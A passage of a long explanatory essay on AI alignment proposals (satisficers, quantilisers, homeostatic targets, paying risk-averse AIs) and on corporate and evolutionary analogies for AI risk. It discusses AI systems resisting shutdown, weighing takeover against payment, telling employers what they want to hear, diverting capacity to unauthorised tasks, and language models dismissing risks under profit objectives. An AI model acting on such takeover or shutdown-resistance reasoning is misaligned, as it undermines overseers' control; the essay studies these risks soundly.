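Byrnes relies on the drive for approval to restrain sympathy, because it makes people respect what others want and take pride in being honest. The two have to be balanced. If sympathy is extremely strong, the machine resorts to the heroin, and if it is extremely weak, it has no effect, so he infers that some strength in between must be useful without overriding everything else. He has no method for finding that strength. He also doesn't show that the useful range is wide enough for an engineer to achieve, or that it would stay the same as the machine grew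 more powerful. In the robot calculation, the necessary weight rose with the stakes.

He also worries that the wish for approval restrains behaviour only among rough equals. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. A machine far cleverer than everyone around it might never face a realistic chance of being caught. If it wanted admiration, it could alter people's brains to make them admire it more.

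He counters that people also try to live up to figures they cannot manipulate, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. He tentatively thinks such pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way. The most promising route he has found begins with a dislike of feeling confused, which grows into pride in being clear and honest with others. He admits that nobody designing a machine from scratch would think of such a roundabout plan.

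### Rules about actions

Carlsmith doubts that a safe machine must resemble a person so closely. He is arguing against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that training will give AI systems strange drives and that the world such systems would most like to create would be worthless to people. Carlsmith accepts that this may be true of an AI that optimises the long-term future as hard as it can. He would rather build one that follows instructions and rejects certain actions, and he thinks such an AI can be safe even if its motives are odd.

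The kind of rule he has in mind applies to the action itself. An agent that refuses to lie considers only whether this statement would be a lie, so it would refuse to tell one lie today even to avoid telling five tomorrow. In the same way, an AI that follows instructions should obey an order to shut down even though it will follow no more instructions afterwards. An agent that aimed to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have the coffee robot's reason to resist.

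Carlsmith compares an AI that values honesty with one that values "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some odd cases. The second AI is harder to predict, but it is dangerous only if the concepts differ in a situation where it could seize power and the difference leads it to do so. He makes a similar point about software that recognises cats, which can label nearly every new photograph correctly even if its concept of a cat is peculiar. The peculiarity matters much more if somebody asks for the most catlike image possible. A rule such as "don't lie" is like the labelling task, because an action only has to satisfy the rule.

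This is a good answer to the claim that motives must be exactly right but, as Carlsmith recognises, a weaker answer to the problem of conflicting motives. People will want some AI systems to pursue results over years, such as making a company profitable, and any rule will then keep the system from a better result. A commenter on his essay predicted that training would make such rules a superficial addition to an AI that still put most of its effort into achieving outcomes. An AI working hard on a task might start to see its operator's power to stop it as an obstacle. The commenter preferred to make keeping the operator in control the AI's main goal, so that the AI would use its skill to maintain that control.

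Carlsmith and Byrnes disagree less than their titles suggest. Carlsmith calls a motive "human-like" if it uses human concepts, so a machine that wanted paperclips, as people understand them, would count. Byrnes asks which inborn drives produce decency. Both want the machine to care about what it is doing now as well as how the future turns out, and both regard the result as unproven. Carlsmith calls relying on superhuman machines with alien motives "extremely scary".

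### Stopping at enough

Other proposals leave the machine's motives unchanged but limit how hard it pursues its objective. The simplest is to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option above some threshold rather than looking for the best one.

Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that a modest target does not guarantee modest behaviour. Suppose a machine scores 1 if at least a hundred paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. It makes a hundred and counts them. It may have miscounted, so its expected score is perhaps 0.999, and a second count would raise that to 0.9999. More paperclips, better cameras and warehouse guards would each raise it slightly further. The machine never becomes certain, so it can always gain by making sure it has enough.

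Carlsmith quotes a similar argument from Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect an AI to use ever more matter and energy to get what it wants "a little more reliably". He replies that this gives the AI some reason to take over, though it may not be the strongest reason it has. The paperclip example supports his reply, because it shows that a small second motive can have a large effect when the main objective is capped. After the first count, the machine can gain only 0.001 more in total, so a weight w of 0.002 against harming people would outweigh all of it.

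The machine in Bostrom's example still maximises, since it pushes the probability of success as high as it can. A true satisficer would accept any plan that met a fixed threshold, such as a 95% chance of producing a hundred paperclips, so it would have no reason to recount them to be more certain. But this rule does not determine which acceptable plan it picks, and it could either buy a box of paperclips or seize a factory.

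*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, raises the related problem that a satisficer might build a maximiser. Building a machine that pursues paperclips without limit is a very reliable way to get a hundred of them, and nothing in a satisficer's goal rules out that plan.

### Quantilisers

Taylor's own proposal, the quantiliser, fills this gap by specifying how the machine chooses among good plans. It starts from a base behaviour, such as the actions a human employee might take, each weighted by how likely the employee would be to take it. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q by weight, and picks from those at random. A 0.1-quantiliser therefore does something a person might have done, chosen from the most promising tenth.

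The attraction is a guarantee about costs that the designers forgot to put into the score. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base behaviour and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Discarding the rest of the actions multiplies the probability of those that remain by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If c(a) is the hidden cost of an action, and is never negative, then adding up over all actions gives

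expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base behaviour

MIRI illustrates the danger of maximising with a machine that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. If one in 10,000 of the plans a human trader might follow would cause a crash costing $1 billion, and one of those is the most profitable plan, a maximiser will always choose it.

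| Fraction kept, q | Highest chance of the crash plan | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the trader) | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | $10 million |
| 0.0001 | Certain | $1 billion |

The designers only need to know that human traders rarely do anything as damaging as causing a crash, not which plan would cause one or even that such a plan exists. Lowering q gives better plans but a weaker guarantee, and adjusting it is one way to apply the moderate pressure that did best in the Goldilocks result of Marklund and colleagues.

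The guarantee covers only one choice, and the risk adds up over repeated choices. A machine that faces a one in 1,000 chance of disaster in each of 1,000 separate choices has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 10% for the trader. If the machine builds a ten-step plan by picking each step from the best tenth, the whole plan can become 10^10 times as likely as it was for a person, so something a person would do once in ten billion attempts could become a certainty. The machine therefore has to rank complete plans, which is much harder than ranking the next step.

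A quantiliser also cannot go far beyond its base behaviour without losing the protection. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser needs a q of about a billionth to have a good chance of finding it, and the guarantee then allows up to a billion times the usual harm. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey concludes that quantilising is better than plain imitation when some fairly common actions do much better than the average one, and that otherwise the machine should imitate.

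The LessWrong reference page *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That may be a little harsh, because a rough version is easy to build with a language model. If someone asks the model for ten plans and carries out the one with the highest score, no plan is more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the model were asked for only one. But this guarantee is relative to the model's own behaviour, so it is useful only if the model rarely proposes anything terrible.

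### Holding a target

Living bodies seldom maximise anything for long. They hold temperature, water and blood sugar near a target, and too much is as bad as too little. An objective that works like this is called homeostatic. A simple version gives a machine the score

−(x − T)²

where x is the current level of something and T is the target. The best possible score is zero. A machine with a target of a hundred paperclips would lose points for making the hundred-and-first, so it has no use for a planet full of them.

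An animal with several targets divides its effort sensibly. Suppose it is 4 units short of food and 1 unit short of rest, and the penalty for each shortage is its square, so the penalties are 16 and 1. One more unit of food reduces the first penalty from 16 to 9, a saving of 7, while one more unit of rest saves only 1, so the animal eats first. As the shortage of food shrinks, rest becomes relatively more urgent, so the animal never pursues one need regardless of how far the other falls short. A fixed exchange rate between goals, like the one that put all 100 units of resources into paperclips, has no such correction.

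A target does not remove the interest in control, though. When x varies by chance, the average score is

−(average of x − T)² − (variance of x)

where the variance is the average squared distance of x from its own average. Suppose a machine keeps an office at 20 degrees on average, with a variance of 4. It can do no better on the average, but it can still gain up to 4 points by making the temperature steadier. People who open windows are a source of variance. If somebody switches the machine off and the office cools to 10 degrees, the score falls to −100, so the machine also has a reason to protect its switch. Grace's thermostat, which builds a mining empire to keep a room at the right temperature, has an objective of this type.

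A target does limit how much the machine can gain. Perfect control of the office could add at most 4 points, so a concern for people worth 5 points would outweigh it. But if the machine adds up its score every day for ten years, perfect control could add up to 14,600 points, and the same concern is far too weak to outweigh that. A homeostatic objective is safest when the machine counts only its near-term score and the target is easy to hold by ordinary means.

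Having a machine keep several targets in balance protects only the things that have a target. A machine that balances heat, humidity and power use may do so at the expense of everyone in the building, because a list of needs can leave out something important just as a list of wants can. Designers who specify a target also still have to get a trained system to respect it. Researchers examined this problem in a set of tests called BioBlue.

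### Paying a cautious machine

Forethought's proposal relies on wants that weaken. MacAskill and Thornley suggest training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the last, whatever else they turn out to want. They recommend a utility function of the form

u = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w now stands for the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility rises quickly at first and can never exceed 1, so the whole universe is worth barely more to this AI than a few hundred dollars.

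Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over and gets nothing if it fails. People offer to pay it for cooperating, and it thinks there is a 51% chance they will keep their word. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want nearly the whole universe as payment. A cautious AI, which values each extra dollar less than the last, compares 0.5 with 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), where x is the offer in dollars, and cooperates for about $394. Spread out as a wage, that is roughly ten cents a day. Even an AI ten thousand times less cautious would accept about $3.94 million, which could be a low price for a superintelligence's labour.

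An AI can also be too risk-averse. In the extreme case, it would choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over a 51% chance of being given $394. MacAskill and Thornley think a wide range of intermediate levels of risk aversion would work, which is an advantage over Byrnes's approach, where the right balance between sympathy and approval is unknown.

Byrnes doubts that such an AI would give honest advice on preventing other, more dangerous AI systems from taking over. If it prefers a guaranteed payment today to a better chance of avoiding disaster later, it may tell its employers what they want to hear to get paid. In *risk averse ais*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter doubted that anything like current training could make a superintelligence reliably cautious. One of the proposal's authors was also unsure, and argued only that the chance of success was high enough to justify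 trying.

If an AI puts its chance of a successful takeover at 60% and its chance of being paid for cooperating at 51%, no offer is large enough to deter it. On a scale where certain, unlimited wealth is worth 1, the offer is worth at most 0.51 to the AI. MacAskill and Thornley therefore expect payment to work on AIs that could still fail to take over, and hope that these AIs would help people make stronger ones safe.

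## What an analogy can show, tested on the corporation

Nobody has built a pure optimiser that can outthink humanity, so both sides often argue by comparing such a machine to natural selection, a disease or a large company. The machine resembles each of these in some ways and differs in many others, which makes the comparisons hard to assess.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the usual form of an argument from analogy. Two things are alike in some known respects and one has a further feature, so the other plausibly has it too. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including colour, a crooked path and smell. Metal points attract laboratory electricity, so he guessed, correctly, that they would also attract lightning, and called for an experiment. In 1785 the philosopher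 Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and spin as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they were also inhabited, but as far as anyone knows, they are not.

### Illustration, possibility and likelihood

How much similarity an analogy needs depends on its purpose. A teacher explaining badly chosen objectives might describe a factory that poisons a river because its accounts don't include the harm to fish. The example only has to make the idea clear, so the factory could be fictional, like King Midas.

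Proving that something is possible takes a real case. If a real company once did great harm that nobody in it wanted, then great harm without malice is possible. To conclude that a machine could do the same, we would also have to show that the machine shares whatever made the harm possible in the company.

Estimating likelihood from an analogy takes far more. Suppose somebody finds that 5 of 100 large companies have caused a disaster and infers that an advanced AI has a 5% chance of causing one. The inference works only if AI systems match companies in everything that affects the rate, including who supervises them and how fast they act. The person making it would also have to justify counting companies rather than, say, universities or lifeboat crews, which would give a different figure.

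A long list of similarities is no help if they have nothing to do with the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of lines. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody would expect lines to. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal link between the shared features and the inferred one, and no known difference in anything essential. John Norton, another philosopher, argues that no general rule makes analogies reliable, and that each depends on particular facts about the thing in question. Their work suggests three tests for an analogy with AI:

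1. Which mechanism do the two cases share?
2. Does that mechanism operate in AI as people actually build it?
3. Does the conclusion stand if one drops the analogy and argues from the mechanism directly?

An analogy that fails the last test can still be useful. Archaeologists inferred that marks on ancient Peruvian pots showed ownership because modern Peruvian potters use similar marks that way, and there may be no other way to find out. AI researchers are in a better position because they can examine the systems themselves.

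### The quarrel over AI analogies

The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that most analogies about AI risk mislead more than they inform. One of his examples compares developing AI to raising a chimpanzee, which is charming when young but may tear off its keeper's face as an adult. Barnett asks why the comparison should be to a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. He accepts that analogies can explain an idea, but thinks anyone using them to estimate a risk should collect all the relevant cases, not just the frightening ones.

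*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, refers readers to Barnett on how analogies can mislead. Its own example is the argument that governments regulate cigarettes because smoking may do more harm than good, so they should regulate AI too. This argument works only if AI is "sufficiently similar in the relevant ways", and we need a further argument about why cigarettes need regulating to decide which ways are relevant.

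Defenders reply that an analogy only draws attention to a mechanism. Somebody who hears about the factory and the river may start to ask what a machine's objective leaves out, and then no longer needs the analogy. This is a good defence of analogies as illustrations, but those who make it concede Barnett's main point, because the evidence then has to come from somewhere else.

*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, includes a more ambitious defence. A pessimist named Doomimir offers human evolution as empirical evidence about AI, calling it "our only example" of an optimisation process that produced general intelligence. Simplicia, an optimist, had hoped for evidence about AI itself, such as research on how training shapes a network. One example can prove that something is possible, but it gives almost no idea of how often it happens. It is also reasonable to ask for evidence about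 AI itself, since developers train AI systems all the time.

Analogies can influence policy even when they prove nothing. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a weapon and a bureaucracy. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which most people recommended law-and-order measures against crime, but the majority was smaller among those who had read about crime as a "virus" than among those who had read about it as a "beast". The virus group gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Maas does not oppose analogies, and says that in some sense a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable. That is true when an analogy is used as an illustration, but an analogy used to make a prediction can be wrong.

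Nugen (2025), in *Darwin in the machine*, criticises AI researchers' use of evolutionary language, particularly when they describe AI as a new species under the same pressures as living things. Nugen thinks such language makes software seem like a separate, autonomous creature and could misinform people about both AI and evolution. This is a reason to choose words carefully, but AI systems and organisms may still share a mechanism even when the comparison between them is badly worded.

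### The corporation on both sides

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell and LeCun drew opposite lessons from the corporation. LeCun said that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be designed to be one. Russell answered that people had created the corporation, a "fixed-objective maximizer", without intending to endanger anybody. In his account, fossil fuel companies foresaw global warming five decades ago and ran a campaign that outwitted the rest of humanity, winning in the real world even though they lost the academic argument. He compared the damage to what economists call externalities, costs that fall on outsiders, such as the people who breathe a factory's smoke. Brette, in *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*, likewise argues that the misaligned entity people fear already exists as the multinational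 corporation.

LeCun found the same example reassuring. He said societies already use laws to correct "super-human and super-intelligent entities, such as corporations and governments". He admitted that these laws occasionally fail, and called that failure a more immediate existential threat than AI. He expected machines to be easier to correct because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective, whereas a law can only add rewards and punishments from outside.

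Russell's example is good evidence that organisations can do serious harm without anyone designing them to. But the harm has not been catastrophic so far, and billions of customers who wanted cheap fuel helped the companies cause it. LeCun's example shows that societies can sometimes change what companies do. Neither example shows how often a powerful machine would cause harm or accept correction.

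Bengio added a worry about scale. He said that when only weak individuals had badly chosen aims, the harm was limited and local. More powerful organisations and tools can cheat more easily, and their mistakes do more harm, which leaves less time to react.

### Pushing against the limits of the law

*Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) tries to identify what companies and learning machines have in common. Both try to maximise something, such as profit or reward, within constraints such as laws or programmed limits. Such a search often ends exactly at a constraint.

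Suppose a factory earns $100 on every tonne it makes, each tonne puts a kilogram of waste into a river, and the law allows 500 kilograms a year. The most profitable legal output is 500 tonnes, which puts the full 500 kilograms into the river. If fish start to die at 450 kilograms, the factory will kill fish without breaking the law. Raising the limit by 100 kilograms would be worth $10,000 a year to the owners, so they would gain by spending anything less than that each year to get the law changed. LaCroix and Bengio regard corporate lobbying as strong evidence that real companies push against legal limits in this way.

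The best solution does not always lie on a limit. If the price falls as a factory sells more, so that the profit on x tonnes is 100x − x²/6, the best output is 300 tonnes, and a legal limit above that makes no difference. A limit matters only when it forbids a more profitable choice. LaCroix and Bengio argue that an agent with more possible actions needs many more rules to contain it, which gives the people who write them more chances to make a mistake.

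Employment contracts and machines' reward functions are also alike in that neither can cover every situation. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the law professor Roberto Tallarita, who calls the AI alignment problem "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". But human contracts rely on law and custom to fill the gaps. A courier told to hurry knows not to drive across a playground, even if nobody has said so, whereas a machine has to get this knowledge, and a reason to act on it, from its training.

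LaCroix and Bengio list many similarities and, as they admit, no differences. They use the analogy to draw a conclusion about companies from machines. Because deep learning, which learns from examples, has outperformed systems of explicit rules at tasks such as translation, they suggest governing companies by broad principles that human judges interpret. They don't mention, for example, that a company can hire lawyers to influence the judge, whereas the text being translated can't try to influence the translator.

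### What the people inside a firm change

The most important difference is that companies consist of people, who have consciences, families and a fear of prison. Suppose that dumping waste would save a company $10 million, with a 5% chance of a $50 million fine. The expected fine is $2.5 million, so a company that cared only about money would dump the waste. But a manager has to give the order. Suppose she would earn a $50,000 bonus and run a 5% risk of a prison sentence that she would pay $2 million to avoid. Avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to her, twice the bonus, so she refuses. If only the company can be punished, she may give the order even when the fine is $300 million and dumping would lose the company money on average.

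A company is therefore a poor example of a pure optimiser. This weakens Russell's case, because a campaign to mislead the public may result as much from executives' ambition and fear for their jobs as from the company's objective. He could answer that if an organisation full of people with consciences does this much harm, a machine without a conscience would do more. That follows only if their consciences restrain the company more than their greed and rivalry make it dangerous, and we can't separate the two effects using the history of corporations.

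LeCun's case holds up less well. The law controls companies largely through the people in them, such as the manager who fears prison or the engineer who talks to a newspaper. Regulators are also about as clever as the people they regulate. Big companies are superhuman only at work that many people can share, such as designing an airliner. Chess is harder to divide up, and in 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who voted on their moves. A machine that was cleverer than its regulators and had no staff would escape much of what makes corporate law effective. Engineers might still be able to rewrite its objective, but the history of corporations is no evidence that they could, because nobody can rewrite a company's objective so directly.

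*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a company, called an A-corp, whose managers and employees are AI systems. Instrumental convergence is usually considered a source of danger, but here the desire for resources lets courts deter an A-corp by threatening to take its resources away. This works only as long as courts can actually do so. The paper also predicts that badly organised A-corps will run out of money, leaving those that pursue a coherent set of goals. These would fit Russell's description better than any existing company, because they would have no human staff with other goals.

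### AI systems told to maximise profit

Experiments can partly test whether a corporate objective affects AI in this way. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) gave eight language models the role of financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer. Each model reviewed a document containing an ambiguous warning sign, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, and an in-house expert's reassurance. In some trials, the instructions also said that the model's primary objective was to maximise profitability, and that it should neither report routine matters nor miss serious ones.

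Across 3,600 trials, which included a third version of the instructions, the profit objective made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk. The share of answers that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. Three of the eight models hardly changed. The models mentioned the risk in over 99% of their written reasoning, so they had not overlooked it.

In a further experiment with four models, he removed the advice about what to report and varied the objective:

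| Objective | Change in risk-dismissing answers |
|---|---|
| Maximise growth | +9.7 points |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 points |
| Use sound business judgment | +7.2 points |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 points |
| Safety only | +0.6 points |

The effect follows the direction of the objective, as the corporate analogy predicts. But "sound business judgment", which is hardly a single-minded objective, had nearly as large an effect as profit. The models may therefore have been imitating how business people talk about risk rather than searching for whatever raised profits. They were also far from ruthless. Most still recommended telling the board, and every model raised the alarm about unambiguous dangers, such as an immediate fire hazard, whatever its objective. All eight models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the much stronger systems of late 2026.

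### The argument without the corporation

Russell's main conclusion does not depend on the corporation analogy. The factory's arithmetic, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes, applies to any capable maximiser and shows how an objective can damage whatever it leaves out. LeCun's conclusion depends more on the analogy. Without it, he needs a direct argument that people could notice a powerful machine's bad behaviour and make it stop.

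*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) attempts a direct argument of this kind about markets. In its economic model, an AI working for a firm divides its capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task. The AI values both the firm's expected profit and a proxy score from that task, and each extra unit of capacity it diverts raises the score by less.

A simplified version shows how prices can restrain such an AI. Suppose it has 100 units of capacity, each unit of useful work adds m to profit, and diverting b units gives a score of 10 ln b. It maximises

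m(100 − b) + 10 ln b

and the best choice is b = 10/m. When useful work earns 1 per unit, the AI diverts 10 units. If useful work becomes scarcer and earns 2 per unit, it diverts only 5. An AI that cared about the proxy score alone would divert all 100 units at any price.

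## Natural selection: one measure of success, creatures with many motives

People who fear that training will give AI systems the wrong goals often cite human evolution as an analogy. Natural selection has a single measure of success, the spread of genes, yet it produced people who care about many other things. The analogy also suggests that optimising for one thing can produce creatures that are not single-minded.

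### Selection without a selector

Natural selection happens wherever individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. A gene's fitness is its expected success in leaving copies, relative to its rivals.

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, illustrates this with the peppered moth, which comes in light and dark forms. Suppose light moths in a sooty city have 300 offspring each and 1% survive to breed, leaving three per moth. Dark moths are harder for birds to see, so 1.33% of their offspring survive, leaving four. If the city starts with ten moths of each kind, seven generations later it has about 22,000 light moths and 164,000 dark ones. The population is then 88% dark, even though nobody chose the dark moths and no moth tried to become darker.

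In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky warns against imagining an "Evolution Fairy" who decides what would be useful in nature. Natural selection is only the process by which genes that leave more copies become more common. It acts separately in each population, so foxes have bodies suited to catching rabbits, and rabbits have bodies suited to escaping foxes. The human retina has its nerves in front of its light-sensitive cells, which leaves a blind spot. An engineer could turn the cells round and reroute the nerves at the same time, but no single mutation does both, and a half-finished change would leave the animal blind.

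Natural selection does not protect anything that makes no difference to the copying of genes. Some wasps paralyse caterpillars so that their larvae can eat them alive. Numbing the caterpillar as well would take the wasp very little effort, but it wouldn't help the wasp's genes get copied, so a gene for it would not spread.

Natural selection is an optimising system, because it filters designs by how well they do on one measure. No amount of success is enough, and no rule excludes cruel methods. But it is not a pure optimiser, because it is not an agent. It cannot plan, or foresee and prevent threats such as the invention of contraceptives, so the arguments about self-protection and power don't apply to it.

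### Why people don't pursue fitness

The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce, and the animal keeps using it whether or not it still helps. Yudkowsky's example in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* is the human taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago both were scarce, and people who liked them did better. A scoop of ice cream contains more of both than anything our ancestors ate, and people enjoy it even when it harms them. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

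Yudkowsky asks in *Thou Art Godshatter* why human brains don't simply aim at fitness. He thinks a creature that did aim only at fitness is possible in principle. It would not need to feel hunger, because it would eat knowing that starving animals leave no offspring. But nobody had the concept of natural selection until the nineteenth century, and animals learned from rewards long before any of them could reason about the distant future. Sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat that keeps an animal alive through the winter, so it can mate in spring and have young in summer. An animal that likes the taste of apples will eat them without knowing any of this.

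When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. This took a much smaller change than redesigning the brain to pursue fitness. Yudkowsky describes the result as one pure utility function "splintered into a thousand shards of desire".

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, add that aiming at fitness would take enormous calculation. A child with no other goal would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly reduces its chance of having children twenty years later, a calculation that pain makes unnecessary. The genome would also have had to supply the idea of genetic fitness, because early humans could not learn about DNA from anything they saw or heard. Food and pain are much easier to specify, because the senses detect them directly.

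### From human evolution to AI

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to introduce a worry about machine learning. Training is a search, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that it scores better on an objective. If the resulting network searches for plans of its own, it must have some objective for choosing among them, and this may differ from the one used in training. In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to training and a human brain corresponds to the network. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

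1. Natural selection shaped human ancestors by a single measure, fitness.
2. It produced people who want food, sex, friends and much else, and who seldom care about fitness itself.
3. Developers train AI systems by a similar process, using an objective of their own.
4. An AI system may therefore come to want something other than its training objective, and pursue it at the objective's expense when circumstances change.

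Yudkowsky and Soares use this analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* presents it as a warning against assuming that developers who keep selecting for friendly answers will get a friendly AI. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares used snack food as an example. A taste for sweet and fatty food led people to eat healthily until they invented Oreos and Doritos. As technology improved, a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them became a large one. He thinks the helpfulness of today's AI systems probably won't carry over to the future either.

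Soares uses condoms to make the same point in an earlier passage, quoted in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* He notes that people who learn how evolution works do not start having sex for the sake of their genes. He calls the similar failure in AI a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities improve suddenly and its good behaviour fails to keep up.

Hubinger and colleagues call human evolution "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and do not expect the analogy to withstand intense scrutiny. An existence proof shows that a process can produce minds whose goals differ from the process's measure of success. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a hostile critique, accepts this much. One example is enough to support the "may" in the conclusion, but Soares's "probably" needs more evidence.

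### One objective, many motives

If the analogy between natural selection and AI training holds, it is evidence against expecting pure optimisers. Natural selection has a single measure of success, fitness, yet it produced creatures that get hungry, fall in love and have conflicting desires. Similarly, an AI trained only to raise a company's profit might end up caring about tidy accounts and winning arguments. People who cite human evolution as a warning about AI therefore have a harder time justifying the prediction of a literal paperclip maximiser.

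But having many motives makes an agent safer only if some of them restrain it or if they have limits, and the analogy with natural selection doesn't guarantee either. For example, one kind of animal might stop eating after 2,500 calories a day, while another eats whatever it finds. In a habitat that never provides more than 2,500 calories a day, they behave identically, so selection favours neither. If the habitat suddenly provides 10,000, the second kind eats until it is sick.

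A limit on an appetite therefore spreads only where creatures could overindulge it and left fewer offspring when they did. Likewise, training would push an AI to develop limits on its motives only if it included situations in which excess lowered the AI's score. A system trained on small tasks might never have had the chance to acquire too much money or computing power.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

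Sotala rejects the first premise. In his view, natural selection favours particular traits, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. He imagines breeding 100 moths to be lighter in colour. Each moth has two copies of a gene for wing colour, and he lets a moth breed if it looks light enough to him.

| Copies of the gene | Moths | Allowed to breed |
|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 |
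| One light, one dark | 48 | 36 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 |

If each breeding moth contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600, giving them fitnesses of 45 and 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favoured the light version, but he was aiming at light wings, and it would be odd to say he was aiming at fitness. Sotala argues that the same reasoning applies when birds do the selecting.

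The favoured traits also keep changing. Dark moths did better when factories blackened English cities, and light ones did better again after the air cleared. Some bacteria gain by making a toxin that kills their rivals, along with its antidote. Once only immune bacteria are left, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that stop making it do better. Making the antidote then becomes wasteful too, and once few bacteria are immune, making the toxin is an advantage again.

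Selection can even reduce a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, so trees replace bushes. But the trees then shade one another and grow trunks with energy that could have gone into fruit, so they all leave fewer offspring than the bushes did.

Sotala argues that natural selection favoured people who cared about their children, and that most people still do. But it also favoured other desires, which people have always weighed against having children. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, had smaller families than farmers long before modern contraception. Sotala concludes, optimistically, that a developer who trains an AI for one constant thing should get a system that wants that thing more reliably than people want children.

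He is right about the biology, and his objection corrects the picture of evolution as an engineer who wanted one thing and got another, but the argument still holds. The taste for sugar spread because sugar kept people alive, and it persisted after sugar began to harm them. This requires only that a trait outlast the conditions in which it was useful, not that evolution ever aimed at fitness.

The breeder chose moths by how light they looked to him, which is only a proxy for having the light gene. Half of the moths with two copies of the dark gene looked light enough, perhaps because of their surroundings, so he bred them too. A developer who rewards answers that look honest will likewise reward some dishonest ones.

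### What natural selection adjusts

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) disputes the third premise. Natural selection changes the genes that determine how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but each brain then learns for itself, and selection never adjusts what it has learned. At two adjustments a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years, while selection makes one small change to the mix of genes each generation. When a generation dies, everything it has learned is lost except what it has passed on through culture. AI training, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that people will use.

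Pope concludes that modern people are not ancient people in a new environment. Both are fresh brains that learned in their own surroundings. A child today learns to love ice cream by eating it, which no child did in the Stone Age. The difference between the two therefore reveals little about how one trained system would behave if its surroundings changed. To repeat what happened in human evolution, a developer would have to

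- build a learning system whose rewards never refer to human values,
- give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process that created it, and
- let it run without supervision or limits.

Pope thinks that no sane developer would do this.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that choosing genes is like choosing a network's design and training settings without doing the training. It may be impossible to write a genome that makes every child grow up wanting one abstract thing, whatever their upbringing. If so, natural selection's failure to produce one is weak evidence about whether training can give a network the right goal.

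Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard would rule out most comparisons between AI and the past. That may be true, but an analogy should no longer persuade us once someone shows that AI lacks the mechanism it relies on. A better reply to Pope is that evolution and training share a different mechanism, in which several goals can lead to equally good results for a long time and then to different results when conditions change.

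Pope's objection still applies to any attempt to use the gap between human wishes and fitness to predict how far an AI's goals will stray. It would be weaker for AI systems that kept learning for years after release with little supervision, because they would be more like the people in his account.

### Whether humans are a success

Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison but draws the opposite lesson. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures a species' success roughly by the number of copies of its genes, and gives humans a score more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape. He argues that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we would expect to find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants. If an AI departed from its makers' wishes only as much as people depart from evolution's measure of success, it might therefore give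 its makers far more of what they wanted than they had ever had.

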